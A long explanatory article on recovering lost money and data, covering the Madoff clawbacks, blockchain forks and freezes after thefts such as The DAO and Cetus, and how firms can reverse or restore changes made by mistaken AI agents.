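Irving Picard, the trustee liquidating Bernard Madoff's firm, has recovered more than $14.5 billion, an unusually large amount for a Ponzi scheme. About $5 billion of it came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, an investor who had withdrawn far more than he deposited. His widow agreed in 2010 to give up $7.2 billion in all, and the rest went to the US government. A separate government fund distributed more than $4.3 billion, including to people who had invested with Madoff through other funds, and made its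 final payments in December 2024.

Picard first had to decide what Madoff owed each customer. Many customers wanted the balance on their last statement, which they had relied on when they retired or bought houses. He used deposits minus withdrawals instead, and a federal appeals court approved this in 2011. The court's reasoning seems right, since Madoff had made up the balances, and paying them would have let him decide who got the remaining money. But the same court later refused to adjust for inflation, so $1 million deposited in 1988 counted the same as $1 million deposited in 2008.

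Customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited, known as net winners, had no claim and could owe money, because they had given value for their withdrawals only up to the amount of their deposits. The table shows what happens to five invented customers who each deposited $1 million.

| Withdrawals | Did the customer act in good faith? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Yes | Claim for $600,000 |
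| $1.5 million, all more than two years before the collapse | Yes | Owes nothing |
| $1.2 million earlier, then $300,000 in the last two years | Yes | Owes $300,000 |
| $1.5 million, all in the last two years | Yes | Owes $500,000 |
| $1.5 million, all in the last two years | No | Can owe the full $1.5 million |

The second and fourth customers made the same profit, but only one has to return it. Picard had tried to recover payments going back six years under New York law. In 2014 the appeals court held that he could not, because the Bankruptcy Code protects most payments that stockbrokers make under securities contracts. Congress wanted to prevent one firm's bankruptcy from undoing trades across the market. Madoff had made no trades for these customers, so there was little to undo, but the court decided that their contracts with him were enough for the protection to apply. The ruling made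 the older payments final, but it left much less money for the customers who had lost theirs.

For customers and banks accused of bad faith, the dispute was over how much they should have noticed. In 2021 the appeals court ruled that a recipient lacks good faith if it knew facts that would have led a reasonable person in its position to investigate, and if an investigation would have uncovered the fraud. The recipient has to prove its good faith. Citibank was the defendant in that case, and a year later a similar test helped it recover its own money from Revlon's lenders.

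Having already spent the money was no defence. Picard sued about 1,000 people and firms, including retired people who had lived on their withdrawals for years and lost their savings when the scheme collapsed. He set up a hardship programme and dropped claims against some who could not pay, since a judgment against someone with no assets would only have added to the legal bills.

Other recipients were abroad, because foreign funds that had invested with Madoff passed their withdrawals on to banks and customers in other countries. The appeals court didn't confirm until 2019 that Picard could pursue those later recipients, and he was still in court against some of them more than 16 years after the collapse. Recipients can also be hard to reach when the claim is much smaller. One company in Borges's survey gave up on recovering a bonus because it couldn't contact its former executives.

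Recovering money for Madoff's victims has cost more than $1 billion in legal fees. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which brokerage firms fund, paid these fees, so they did not reduce the victims' share. In most bankruptcies, the costs come out of whatever the trustee recovers. The law doesn't let trustees pursue a preference for a business debt below $8,575. Similarly, Rule 10D-1 lets a company stop trying to recover a bonus if hiring outsiders to enforce its policy would cost more than the bonus, but the company must first make a reasonable attempt. The Madoff recoveries show what a trustee can do with rich recipients, full bank records and outside funding for legal fees. A firm trying to recover $40,000 may have the records but lacks the other two advantages.

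### When an AI agent caused the loss

An AI agent has no pay, savings or property, and no court treats it as a legal person, so nobody can claw anything back from it. A claim has to go to the firm that used the agent or to whoever gained from what it did.

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after he had travelled. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Because this was compensation from the firm at fault, the passenger didn't need to show that the airline had gained anything.

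A firm that wants its own money back does need to find someone who gained. Suppose that its agent costs it about $40,000.

| What the agent did | Who gained | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a supplier's $40,000 invoice twice | The supplier | Good. The supplier normally has to return the second payment |
| Paid $40,000 to a thief posing as the supplier | The thief | Poor, unless a bank freezes the money in time |
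| Sold $44,000 of goods for $4,000 | The customer | Doubtful, unless the customer realised it was a mistake |
| Deleted an order and lost a $40,000 sale | Perhaps a competitor, which did nothing wrong | None. The firm can only seek damages from the agent's developer |

Many of the mistakes that AI agents make probably belong in the last row. Deleting files or missing deadlines destroys value without transferring it to anyone, which leaves nothing to claw back.

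The outcome in the third row depends on what the customer knew, which is hard to judge when the customer is also using software. A Singapore case raised a similar question. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led the trading program of a firm called B2C2 to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to do so. Quoine had argued that B2C2 must have known the buyers were making a mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit such errors. One judge dissented, reasoning that anyone who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

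The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed instructions. It suits an AI agent less well, because the agent's developer may have no idea which deals it will make. A firm could then keep almost any windfall by leaving the buying to an agent. It seems fairer to ask what the firm would have realised when a person next looked at its accounts, and whether it had spent the money by then. This is close to the good-faith test in the Madoff cases.

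Clawbacks that don't depend on fault are fairly easy to apply when an AI agent causes the error. If an AI bookkeeping agent had made the delivery-cost errors at Macy's, the company would have had to restate its accounts and recover the same bonuses. Section 304 would be harder to use because the SEC would have to show misconduct, probably by a person, such as a manager who knew that the agent was inventing entries and let it continue.

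If an insolvent firm's agent pays one supplier ahead of the others, the bankruptcy trustee can also recover that payment, whatever the agent intended. The supplier's best defence is that the payment was routine, but that defence would fail if the agent had started paying far earlier than usual. If the firm owes compensation for damage its agent did, the victims have to share the firm's remaining assets with its other creditors. The trustee may be able to add to those assets by recovering dividends the firm paid while it was insolvent.

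The developer is often the richest party to claim against, but software contracts commonly limit what a supplier owes, often to about a year's fees. A firm that pays $20,000 a year for an agent could recover at most $20,000 of a $40,000 loss. It can ask for a higher limit on the actions that worry it most, such as payments, or keep back part of the fee until it has checked the agent's work. It can also hold back part of its own staff's bonuses. Most companies' wider clawback policies require misconduct, and a manager who switched on a faulty agent in good faith has committed none. If a manager's bonus depends on what the agent earns or saves, the firm should therefore pay part of it a year later, and write into the terms that it will recalculate the bonus if the agent's results turn out to be wrong.

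## Changing a blockchain's ledger to return stolen funds

A clawback works only if a court can find the recipient and order them to pay. In June 2016 an anonymous attacker took about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from an investment fund, and no bank held the money. About five weeks later, Ethereum's users took it back by installing software that changed the balances. People still cite that decision when they ask for similar changes after large thefts.

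### Why nobody can cancel an entry

On a public blockchain, thousands of computers each keep a copy of the ledger and check every new entry against the same rules. An owner spends money by signing a transaction with a secret key. In 2016, people called miners earned ether by running computers that competed to collect Ethereum's transactions into blocks, each linked mathematically to the one before. No official or card issuer can cancel an entry. Anyone can edit their own copy, but the other computers will ignore the edit because it breaks the rules.

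Moving money without the owner's key therefore requires a rule change that most users adopt. A soft fork only adds restrictions, such as a ban on payments from a certain account. Older software still accepts the resulting blocks, so a majority of miners can impose a soft fork. A hard fork allows something that older software rejects. Users must update to follow the new rules, and if enough people refuse, the chain splits in two.

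### The DAO and the theft

The fund's creators called it The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation. It had no managers. Investors voted on which projects to pay for, and a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, held the money. In April and May 2016, about 18,000 people bought its tokens with nearly 12 million ether, which was roughly 15% of all ether in existence and worth about $150 million at the time.

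Investors who wanted to leave could split off into a new fund, a child DAO, and take their share with them. *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares the flaw in this process to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account. Sirer, a computer scientist, had called for a moratorium on The DAO three weeks before the attack. On 17 June the attacker's program requested a split, and when the ether arrived, it requested another before The DAO had updated the balance. It repeated this many times within a single transaction, taking ether worth between $50 million and $60 million.

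But the attacker couldn't spend the stolen ether yet, because it was in a child DAO, and a new child DAO could not pay anything out for about 27 days. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-creator, explained this that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) and told users that they had time to discuss what to do. Meanwhile, volunteers known as white hats used the same flaw to drain the rest of The DAO before another thief could. By 28 June they held about 70% of the fund's ether and the attacker held about 30%.

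### A freeze that failed

Buterin's announcement also proposed a soft fork that would make invalid any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its child funds, without reversing any earlier transactions.

*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) describes how miners were to decide on the freeze by adjusting the limit on how much computation a block can hold, measured in units called gas. The limit stood at 4.7 million, and miners could nudge it up or down. Those who wanted the freeze would lower it, and the freeze would start if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, expected around 30 June. Miners who did nothing therefore counted as opposed. The freeze would also have trapped people who had split off honestly, so the developers proposed a later update to release them.

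Two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by security researchers, explained why the freeze was dangerous. Miners normally collect a fee for running a program even if it fails. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to run a program to learn whether it withdrew ether from The DAO, and if it did, discard the result and receive no fee. Anyone could therefore keep miners busy for free by sending long, pointless calculations that ended with such a withdrawal. Miners couldn't reliably spot these programs beforehand, because a program can hide which account it will call until it runs. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, a notice on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, confirmed the flaw the same day, and the developers abandoned the soft fork.

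Hacking Distributed estimated that without any fork, investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money. The 30% figure assumes the white hats could return everything they held.

### Who decided on the hard fork

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit organisation that paid for much of the development of Ethereum's software, said that the choice wasn't its to make. According to *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), the foundation would use Carbonvote, a website where people voted with the ether they owned. The result would determine the default setting in Geth, the foundation's own version of the software, but users could still choose the other setting.

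OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles, gives the result as 3.96 million ether (87%) in favour and 0.57 million against. About 82 million ether existed, so turnout on those figures was 5.5%. Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin* reports that Buterin later put it at 4.5%. The count closed only about a day after Wilcke's post of 15 July, though the site had been collecting votes before then.

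A coin vote also gives the rich more say. Buterin conceded this in his essay *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), which lists other weaknesses, such as the ease of bribing voters. In his view, a vote like Carbonvote is only a signal, because each user still has to install the software.

Such signals have a lot of influence, though. At one mining pool, whose members mine together and share the rewards, 65% of the vote was against supporting the fork. The pool supported it anyway, because the other large pools had done so and any blocks it mined on an abandoned chain would probably be worthless. About 85% of miners were on the new chain on 20 July, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), but fewer may have wanted the fork.

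### What the fork changed

The developers finalized a list of 116 accounts at block 1,880,000. According to *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the list contained The DAO, all of its child funds, and a side account for each. At the start of block 1,920,000, the updated software moved all the ether in those accounts, about 12 million, to a new contract called WithdrawDAO. Nobody had signed the transfer, so the old software rejected it. The rules for ordinary transactions stayed the same.

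The fork compensated The DAO's investors with a new transfer and left the old entries unchanged. Every block before 1,920,000 is identical on both chains, and anyone can still look up the theft on Ethereum. People often say that the fork rewound history, and Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, an article in Fortune, called it "a full rollback" of the malicious transactions. A real rollback to 17 June would have cancelled 33 days of everybody's payments, including those that had nothing to do with The DAO.

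To get a refund, a token holder gave the contract permission to take her tokens and then asked it to pay. The rate was 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens. A holder of 10,000 tokens got

10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 ether

The refund contract paid 100 ether for 10,000 tokens, exactly what early buyers had paid. The price had risen during the sale, so someone who bought on the last day had paid 150 ether for the same number of tokens. Her other 50 ether had to come from the side account, through a separate contract that the developers were still checking on the day of the fork.

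A second function of the contract let The DAO's curators, a group of trusted volunteers, withdraw the surplus but nothing else. Counting tokens at their refund value, the surplus was

surplus = ether in the contract + tokens already refunded − all tokens

If the contract starts with 12 million ether against tokens worth 11.5 million, the surplus is 0.5 million. After holders withdraw 4.5 million, the contract has 7.5 million left, and the surplus is still 0.5 million (7.5 + 4.5 − 11.5). The curators could therefore never take ether that a token holder had yet to claim. They needed the surplus for special cases, such as investors who had honestly split from the DAO and so no longer had tokens to hand in.

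CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, counted 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours and reported that investors had soon taken out about 43% of the money. According to ValueTheMarkets' *Remembering The DAO Hack*, about 75,000 ether was still unclaimed in early 2026, when it became a fund worth nearly $220 million for improving Ethereum's security.

The contract paid whoever held the tokens, who wasn't always the person the theft had hurt. Suppose an investor panicked in June and sold 10,000 tokens for the equivalent of 60 ether. When the buyer collected 100 ether for them in July, the investor's loss of 40 became permanent. Even a refund that worked as designed couldn't compensate her, because the contract couldn't distinguish people who had sold in a panic from those who had sold at a profit in May.

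### The arguments over the fork

Opponents of the fork said that "code is law". In *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, written for people who kept the old chain, Arvicco (2016) says the slogan means only that transactions on the blockchain are final. On this view, investors could still have pursued the thief under criminal law, but users shouldn't have altered the ledger for them. Someone claiming to be the attacker went further and argued that taking the ether had broken none of the contract's rules.

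That last claim is too broad, because it would make any bug a term that the investors had accepted. Arvicco's version is more serious. People use a blockchain so that nobody can take their money by deciding that they shouldn't have it, and after July 2016 Ethereum's users knew that a majority could. But a majority had always been able to, because code could be law only as long as most people kept running it, and any group of users can install different software whenever they like. Buterin had already mentioned in his first announcement that a community could "hard fork" its way out of some bugs.

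A related objection was that each coin should be worth the same as any other, whatever its history. If users can remove ether from a bad owner, a careful buyer has to check who held it before. The fork did little damage of this kind, because it took ether only from The DAO's accounts, and no one who had accepted ether in a normal trade lost any.

Critics also pointed to conflicts of interest. Morris notes that influential people who lobbied for the fork had money in The DAO, so they were voting on their own refund. One could reply that opponents had interests too, and that any large holder of ether gained if the price recovered, but that doesn't make the process look any better. A stock exchange would not let officials rule on trades in shares they owned. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd, a Bitcoin developer, worries instead that the people who write the software can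 strongly influence which version everyone runs. He argues that they should therefore have as little control as possible over such a decision.

Some people thought the fork was unnecessary. A page on Ethereum Classic's website says that the white hats had already recovered 70% of the money and could have recovered the rest on the old chain if the fork hadn't interrupted them. That is possible, but the attacker ended up with his share on the old chain, and by early September he was free to sell at least some of it. The fork probably saved investors from a certain loss of 30% of their money and from the risk of losing more.

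The fork's supporters worried about the whole network as well as the investors. Ethereum was planning to replace mining with a system in which people who own ether approve the blocks, so a thief with a large share might have had a dangerous amount of power. OpenSea describes the risk as 15% of all ether in hostile hands, but that was the whole fund. Once the white hats had moved the rest of it, the attacker held only 4% to 5% of all ether. The risk to the network was therefore a better reason to act quickly in June than to carry out a hard fork in July.

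Another objection was that returning the money once would lead to demands to do it every time. The first big test came in November 2017, when a user accidentally destroyed a program that many Ethereum wallets relied on, locking up about 514,000 ether. Unlocking it would have taken nothing from anybody, but in a coin vote the following April, 55% opposed the change and 39% supported it, and the developers never adopted it. Osterrieder (2025), in lecture slides on the fork, calls the DAO transfer the only edit of its kind in Ethereum's history. The repeated rescues that opponents feared haven't happened, though this may be because the 2016 fight was so unpleasant.

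### Ethereum Classic and the split

Some people kept running the old software, and on their chain, without the fork, the attacker still had the ether. Many users expected this chain to die within days because miners had little reason to work for coins no one would buy. Then the cryptocurrency exchange Poloniex listed the old chain's coins as ether classic, and others such as Kraken followed. Ethereum Classic (2025), an anniversary post, says that some miners with no stake in The DAO also moved over to support the original rules. On 13 August the old chain's supporters published a declaration of independence (2016).

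Because the two chains had the same history up to the fork, everyone who owned ether now owned the same amount on both.

| Holder on 20 July 2016 | On Ethereum | On Ethereum Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 ether and no DAO tokens | 10 | 10 |
| An investor with 10,000 DAO tokens | 100, from the refund contract | Up to about 70, which the white hats paid out later |
| The attacker | Nothing from The DAO | About 3.6 million |

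In September, Morris valued all ether classic at $119 million and the thief's share at about 5% of that, or about $6 million. The reversal had cut the thief's gain by about 90%. It also gave ordinary holders of ether a second asset they could sell.

The split also exposed users to replay attacks. A signed transaction looked the same on both chains, so a payment made on one could also go through on the other. If someone sent 10 ether classic to an exchange, anybody could copy the transaction onto Ethereum and move 10 of that person's ether. Buterin warned users about these attacks on the day of the fork, and developers later changed the transaction format to prevent them.

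Ethereum kept most of the developers, and ether classic is now worth far less than 1% as much in total as ether, according to Sirer. Its supporters still regard their choice as a moral one, as does Burns (2025) in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*. But they couldn't fully keep the promise of a permanent ledger. According to Osterrieder's slides, attackers gained majority control of Ethereum Classic's mining three times in 2020. Someone with most of the mining power can replace recent blocks and spend the same coins twice. A small chain may therefore be easier for a criminal to alter than a large one, even if the small chain's users refuse on principle to alter the ledger and the large chain's users have done so before.

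### Bybit in 2025

The DAO's investors were lucky that the stolen money stayed in place for weeks, that everyone knew which accounts held it, and that a fairly small community could discuss the problem and update its software. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, most of it in the form of 401,000 ether. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of another exchange, publicly asked Buterin to roll the chain back.

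No vote followed. Within hours the thieves had split the ether among dozens of addresses. They soon began swapping it for bitcoin, which is on a separate blockchain that an Ethereum fork could not change, and had converted nearly all of it in about ten days. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers, explained that a repeat of 2016 was out of the question partly because the theft looked like an ordinary valid transaction. Bybit's own staff had signed it after attackers tampered with the web page on which they approved transfers. Also, by 2025 trades, loans and transfers to other chains depended on Ethereum balances around the clock, so a rollback would have harmed many people besides the thieves.

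The theft also came to only about 0.3% of all ether, against more than 4% in the 2016 theft, so Ethereum itself was in no danger. Within three days, Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to cover its customers' balances, which required wealthy partners and solid profits. Two months after the theft, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators had frozen about 4% of the money.

The thieves also took 15,000 units of a token called cmETH, worth about $43 million. Anyone who wanted to exchange cmETH for ether had to wait eight hours, and the token's issuer used that time to block the withdrawal and take the tokens back.

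### Cetus, and a ledger with about 100 decision makers

The reversal most like the DAO's took place on Sui, a newer blockchain where a little over 100 organisations, called validators, approve transactions. On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on Sui, and took about $223 million. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but within hours validators began refusing every transaction from the attacker's two Sui addresses, which still held about $162 million.

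Ethereum's developers had failed to build this kind of freeze in 2016. Sui's validators could do it safely because they checked only who had signed a transaction, which takes very little computation, and didn't have to run a program to see what the transaction would do. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with two-thirds of the voting power, so validators with a little over one-third can block it by refusing.

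Refusing the attacker's transactions was not enough to return the money, because nobody else had the keys to the accounts. On 27 May the validators started voting on a software update that would let a designated address move money out of the two accounts. The update passed two days later with 90.9% of the voting power in favour. The money went to a wallet controlled jointly by the foundation behind Sui, a security firm and Cetus. Cetus added its own reserves and a loan from the foundation, and reopened on 8 June with most of its customers' money restored. It promised to make up the rest with its own tokens over the following year.

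The process took 17 days, about half as long as the DAO rescue. Critics said that a network whose validators can vote to empty an account isn't decentralised. They have a point, since governments can also find 100 organisations and pressure them. But respecting decentralisation would have meant letting a thief keep $162 million that belonged to thousands of people, most of whom had probably never thought about whether the network was decentralised.

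### The freezes of late 2025 and 2026

On 3 November 2025 an attacker stole about $128 million from Balancer, a trading program that ran on several blockchains. The users of each blockchain had to decide separately how to respond, so their decisions can be fairly compared. The table gives two of these decisions and two from later thefts.

| Network | Amount | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
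| Berachain | About $12.8 million of the Balancer theft | The validators | Stopped the network the same day. The person who held the money returned it within days |
| Gnosis Chain | About $9.4 million of the Balancer theft | The validators | Froze the money in November and moved it with a hard fork on 22 December |
| Flow | About $3.9 million, stolen on 27 December 2025 | The Flow Foundation and the validators | Stopped the network within hours, proposed a rollback and then dropped it |
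| Arbitrum | About $71 million of $292 million stolen through the lending project KelpDAO on 18 April 2026 | A security council, by at least nine votes out of twelve | Moved the money to a locked address about two days after the theft |

The largest share of the Balancer theft was on Ethereum, which did not fork. StakeWise, a company that issues its own token, still recovered about $19 million there because its contract let it take tokens away from an address. Issuers can sometimes recover stolen tokens this way without a fork.

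Flow is the only case here in which the people in charge proposed to rewind the ledger's history, as many people think Ethereum did. An attacker had created counterfeit tokens and moved about $3.9 million off the network. The foundation wanted to return the ledger to its state before the attack, which would have erased about six hours of everyone's transactions. Companies that run bridges, which carry value between blockchains, objected immediately. They hadn't heard about the plan beforehand, and the rewind wouldn't have changed their bridges' entries on other networks.

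Suppose that during those six hours Ana moved $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum and Ben moved $1,000 from Ethereum to Flow. A rollback would leave Ana with $1,000 on each chain and Ben with nothing on either. Someone would have had to find everyone in Ana's position and persuade them to give the money back, though they had no part in the theft. When the stolen sum is small, a rollback can easily do more harm than the theft. The foundation dropped the plan within days, kept the honest transactions and destroyed the counterfeit tokens instead.

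Arbitrum, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, has the clearest rules on who may act. Its users elect a council of twelve, and any nine members together can change the network's contracts in an emergency. Users know this before they deposit money, which is better than finding out during a theft that validators have the power. A council can still make mistakes, and this one could not reach three-quarters of the stolen money.

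### What a victim can still do

The small community matters mainly because it can agree before the money moves. Sui's validators needed hours, and the attacker had left most of the money in two accounts. Ethereum's users needed five weeks in 2016, and had that long only because of The DAO's waiting period. Once stolen money has crossed to another blockchain, a fork on the first one can't bring it back, and victims can only ask the white hats, issuers and exchanges along its route for help.

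Someone who discovers a theft should therefore send the thief's addresses at once to whoever issued the stolen tokens, to the exchanges where the thief may try to sell, and to the network's validators if there are few of them. Campaigning for a fork is a waste of time on a large network such as Ethereum or Bitcoin. It is more useful to prepare before a theft. Anyone who stores large sums in a contract can build in a delay on large withdrawals and name a party who can cancel them during the delay. Honest users will have to wait a few hours for their money, and the party with the power to cancel becomes a target for thieves. The eight-hour delay on cmETH withdrawals, which saved $43 million, still seems worth these drawbacks.

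## Restoring files, databases and systems that an AI agent changed

A company can restore its own files and databases without the agreement that blockchain users must reach before anyone can move stolen money back. If it saved a copy before an AI agent made a mistake, it can often restore that copy within minutes. The usual problem is that this also overwrites the work people have done since the mistake.

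### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi, whose preprint of November 2026 sets out the three conditions for exact restoration, sort agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
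| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds unsaved text |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to a customer |

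A class describes an action that works as intended, so it does not cover the risk that a tool will malfunction. An action with several effects gets the highest class of any of them. If an edit is labelled R1 because a copy was saved, the system has to confirm that it has the copy before making the edit. Otherwise, the edit goes back to a higher class.

Zhai and colleagues use four classes and call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. But Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. A correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a list of salaries. An operator who has to label the email tool before knowing what the agent will write should probably assume that a correction won't be enough.

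Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 labels and gave his own rating to 148 of them.

| Class | Tools with this label | Share of all tools | Labels he rated | Labels he confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
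| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 100% | 148 | 75 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are labelled R4 and only 31 are labelled R1. These counts don't measure how often agents use each tool, and an agent may use one harmless tool a thousand times for each time it uses a dangerous one.

The labels are also unreliable. AI software helped to draft them and proposed most of Sufi's ratings, which he approved in batches. Even so, he confirmed only half of the labels he checked. The sample drew about equally from small and large classes, so agreement across the whole collection would be nearer three-quarters, mainly because read-only tools are easy to identify.

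He confirmed 17 of the 80 labels in the middle classes. He moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change and who could carry out the recovery, which depend on the company using the tool. Operators should therefore check a published R1 label against their own systems before relying on it.

The hints that toolmakers attach to their own MCP tools, such as "read-only", are no substitute for labelling what the tools do. Waghmare and Sufi could compare hints with their labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 of them. Ten of the tools that they labelled irreversible had hints implying that the tools had no effect.

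### Undoing an edit without losing someone else's

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest restores the whole old file. A more cautious one does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. The merge removes the changes the agent made and keeps those other people have made since.

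Here is how that would work on a hotel's guide for guests.

| Line | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in | From 3 p.m. | From 2 p.m. | From 2 p.m. | From 3 p.m. |
| Breakfast | Until 10 a.m. | Until 10 a.m. | Until 11 a.m. | Until 11 a.m. |
| Parking | $10 | $15 | $12 | A person decides |

The agent raised the price of parking to $15, and a colleague then changed it to $12. No program can determine whether she was fixing the agent's mistake or offering a discount on a price she thought was correct.

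The researchers tested three methods on four versions of a file in four situations, making 48 tests. The versions differed only in their characters and line endings. In one situation, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand and withheld the agent's edit every time. The table gives the other results, which were the same for all four files.

| After the agent's edit | Put the old file back | Put it back only if nobody has changed it | Three-way merge |
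|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Putting an old file back always erases later edits, so "four out of four" isn't a success rate. The tests also used small files and made the edits one after another, so they don't show what happens when someone is typing during the restoration. They do show that a saved copy isn't enough, because the method also has to detect that the file has changed.

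A merge can also succeed but leave the file wrong. Suppose a colleague had added a line to the guide saying that the café opens at 2 p.m., in time for check-in. The merge would keep her line, because the agent never touched it, and move check-in back to 3 p.m. The program compares text and can't detect that her line was based on the agent's mistake, so someone who knows the hotel has to read the result.

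### Git and databases

Most software developers use Git to keep the history of their files. Each commit is a saved version with a note of who made it. Waghmare and Sufi labelled the commit tool R1 because Git has a documented way to undo a commit. In the ordinary case, the undo worked in both of their tests.

It failed in two less ordinary cases. One involved a developer who was halfway through combining two people's work, which Git also calls a merge. Until a merge is finished, Git keeps marker files that identify the other person's version. The researchers had an agent's tool commit at that point and then undid the commit. This restored the developer's files exactly but not the markers, so the next commit would look like an ordinary change, and Git would have no record that it already contained the other person's work.

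In the other case, a colleague made a commit after the agent's. The undo instruction told Git to go back one version, which was correct only until she added her commit. After that, it removed her commit from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. Her file stayed on the disk, so she hadn't lost her work, but she would have had to notice that her commit was missing. A check prevented this: it blocked the undo if the agent's commit was no longer the newest.

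The researchers also tested SQLite, a small database program. If an agent creates a table by mistake, the obvious remedy is to delete it. When the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind an empty internal table, which is harmless and explains the label R2. But if someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, that row was lost too. The database then matched its state before the agent's mistake, so a check that compared only those two states would have counted the recovery as a success.

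For changes to existing rows, they got better results from an update with a condition. Suppose an agent changes a room's price from $100 to $120. The update sets the price back to $100 only if it is still $120. If a colleague has since changed it to $110, her price stays. If she has changed a different room instead, the update restores the first room's price without affecting her change.

The tests didn't cover one case where this method fails. If the manager saw the $120 price and decided to keep it, the database looks the same as if nobody had noticed, and the update changes the price back to $100. A record of who had approved the price would help, but few databases store decisions to leave a value unchanged.

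The tool that made these price changes is labelled R4 because each change is permanent by the time the tool finishes, so the database's own rollback command can't cancel it. The researchers could still restore the rows from saved values. The commit tool is labelled R1, but they couldn't always restore what it changed. The label gives a first guess, but whether a change can be undone also depends on which copies exist and what work people have done since.

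Unsaved text is harder to recover. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing a half-written form, plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of them. If the web page had saved every change as the person typed, the text survived in all three browsers. They tested the browsers in different ways, so Safari itself may not be the cause of the difference, but an operator can't count on the browser's "reopen tab" command.

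### The order of work

Suppose a hotel chain's database holds 1,000 bookings. At noon an AI agent deletes 200 of them, mistaking them for duplicates. By the time somebody notices at 3 p.m., staff have taken 30 new bookings.

| What the chain does | The 200 deleted bookings | The 30 new bookings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Missing | Kept | 830 |
| Puts the noon copy over the live database | Back | Lost | 1,000 |
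| Copies the 200 bookings into the live database | Back | Kept | 1,030 |

A full restoration gives the most reassuring total, the same 1,000 that the chain had at noon. But it is arguably worse than doing nothing for the 30 new guests, who have confirmations for bookings that are no longer in the chain's records. In the third row, everyone has a booking, but some of the 30 may have taken rooms that belonged to the 200. The database won't report a conflict, since these are separate bookings, so staff will have to look for rooms sold twice and find another room for one of the guests in each case.

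The operator should first stop the agent, as Knight Capital should have stopped its router. Closing the chat window may not be enough, because the agent may have scheduled further jobs or started other programs. The operator should also revoke any passwords and access tokens the agent could use, including those it could find itself.

Next, someone should save the present state, damage included. It contains the 30 new bookings and the evidence of what the agent did, and the chain can return to it if the restoration goes wrong. They should also stop any automatic deletion of old copies, because the time available to reverse a mistake can be short. Railway, which hosts software and databases for other firms, says in its *Backups* documentation that it keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If a firm finds a mistake after a week, every daily copy from before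 the mistake will have been deleted, and the best weekly copy may be several days older than the mistake.

The chain then has to find out what has changed since noon. The agent's log should list the rows it touched, and the database's own records may show the rest. The chain also has to check what automatic jobs have done, such as a nightly program that sends the next day's arrivals to the cleaners. It should ask the staff too, because some of them will have noticed the missing bookings and re-entered a few by hand.

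The next step is the merge, which is safest when the old copy sits beside the live database instead of replacing it. SingleStore, another database company, describes how to do this in its documentation, *Online Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*. The support team copies the database under a new name, and the customer winds the copy back to a moment before the mistake, then copies the lost rows into the live database, which stays in use throughout. The copy may lack changes from the last few minutes before it was made, but this matters little if the mistake happened hours earlier.

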